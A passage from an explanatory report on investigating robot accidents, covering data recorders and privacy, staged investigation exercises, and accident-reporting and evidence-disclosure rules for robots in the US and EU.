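Privacy is a better objection to recorders, especially at home, where leaked pictures from robot vacuums have already embarrassed people. Grieman, who worked on the project, describes a recorder that keeps everything the robot acts on, which may include voices, images and even brain activity. A vacuum's recorder could leave out the pictures and keep only the software's labels for them. An investigator could tell that the software had labelled a pile of waste as "floor", but not whether the picture was too dark for anyone to recognise the waste.

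A recorder also can't store what the robot never sensed. The Moscow chess robot's log would probably contain nothing about the boy's hand, and that gap would show that the software had no model of people.

Winfield and colleagues also want investigators to interpret the recorder's data, as in aviation, where investigations aim to prevent the next accident. They have tried the process in a series of staged accidents. They report that in the one with a wearable robot, volunteers played the victim, the witnesses and the investigators, who asked what had happened, why, and what changes would prevent a repeat. The exercise shows that people can combine testimony with robot data. A harder test would give one team the data and another only the witnesses, then compare how often each found the cause the organisers had planted.

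Proper investigations would also need an institution to run them. Aviation has permanent investigators with legal powers, but nobody has an equivalent job for delivery robots or dancing humanoid robots. The police in Tempe came closest, but they were investigating whether a crime had been committed.

### What companies must report and disclose

American airlines are legally required to report accidents to the authorities. The AI Incident Database's founders contrasted this with intelligent systems, which had no such requirement. There is still none for many of the robots in homes and public places.

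In the United States, makers and sellers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A robot vacuum or mower is clearly a consumer product, but a delivery robot that a company runs as a service may not be. The federal order that requires companies to report crashes of automated cars doesn't generally cover pavement robots, though a city can require reports as a condition of its permit.

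The EU's General Product Safety Regulation makes a similar distinction. Since December 2024, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities of accidents in which a consumer product killed someone or seriously harmed their health. The rule probably doesn't cover robots that their owner operates for the public, such as Starship's in Tallinn, or property damage such as a broken window.

CSET proposes several clearly defined triggers for reporting, with a quick, basic report after a severe event and a root-cause analysis later. This approach would suit robots well. For delivery robots, a city could require a report on every injury within days, and yearly totals of collisions, blocked pavements and miles driven. The mileage would supply the missing denominator for calculating injury and collision rates.

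The EU's new Product Liability Directive may bring out more evidence in court. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Once an injured person has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A manufacturer could therefore lose a case by refusing to release a robot's video.

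The Tallinn robot was already in use before the date, so the old rules presumably apply to it. The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers and importers, so it covers Starship, which builds its own robots, but not a firm that only rents out a humanoid for a show. It also offers nothing to people whom a robot blocks but doesn't hurt.

Most importantly, a duty to disclose evidence does not require a company to record it. A company whose robots keep no logs has little to hand over, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to store less. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, partly addresses this by requiring some machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year. But those records are kept for national authorities to request, and an injured pedestrian has no direct right to see them.
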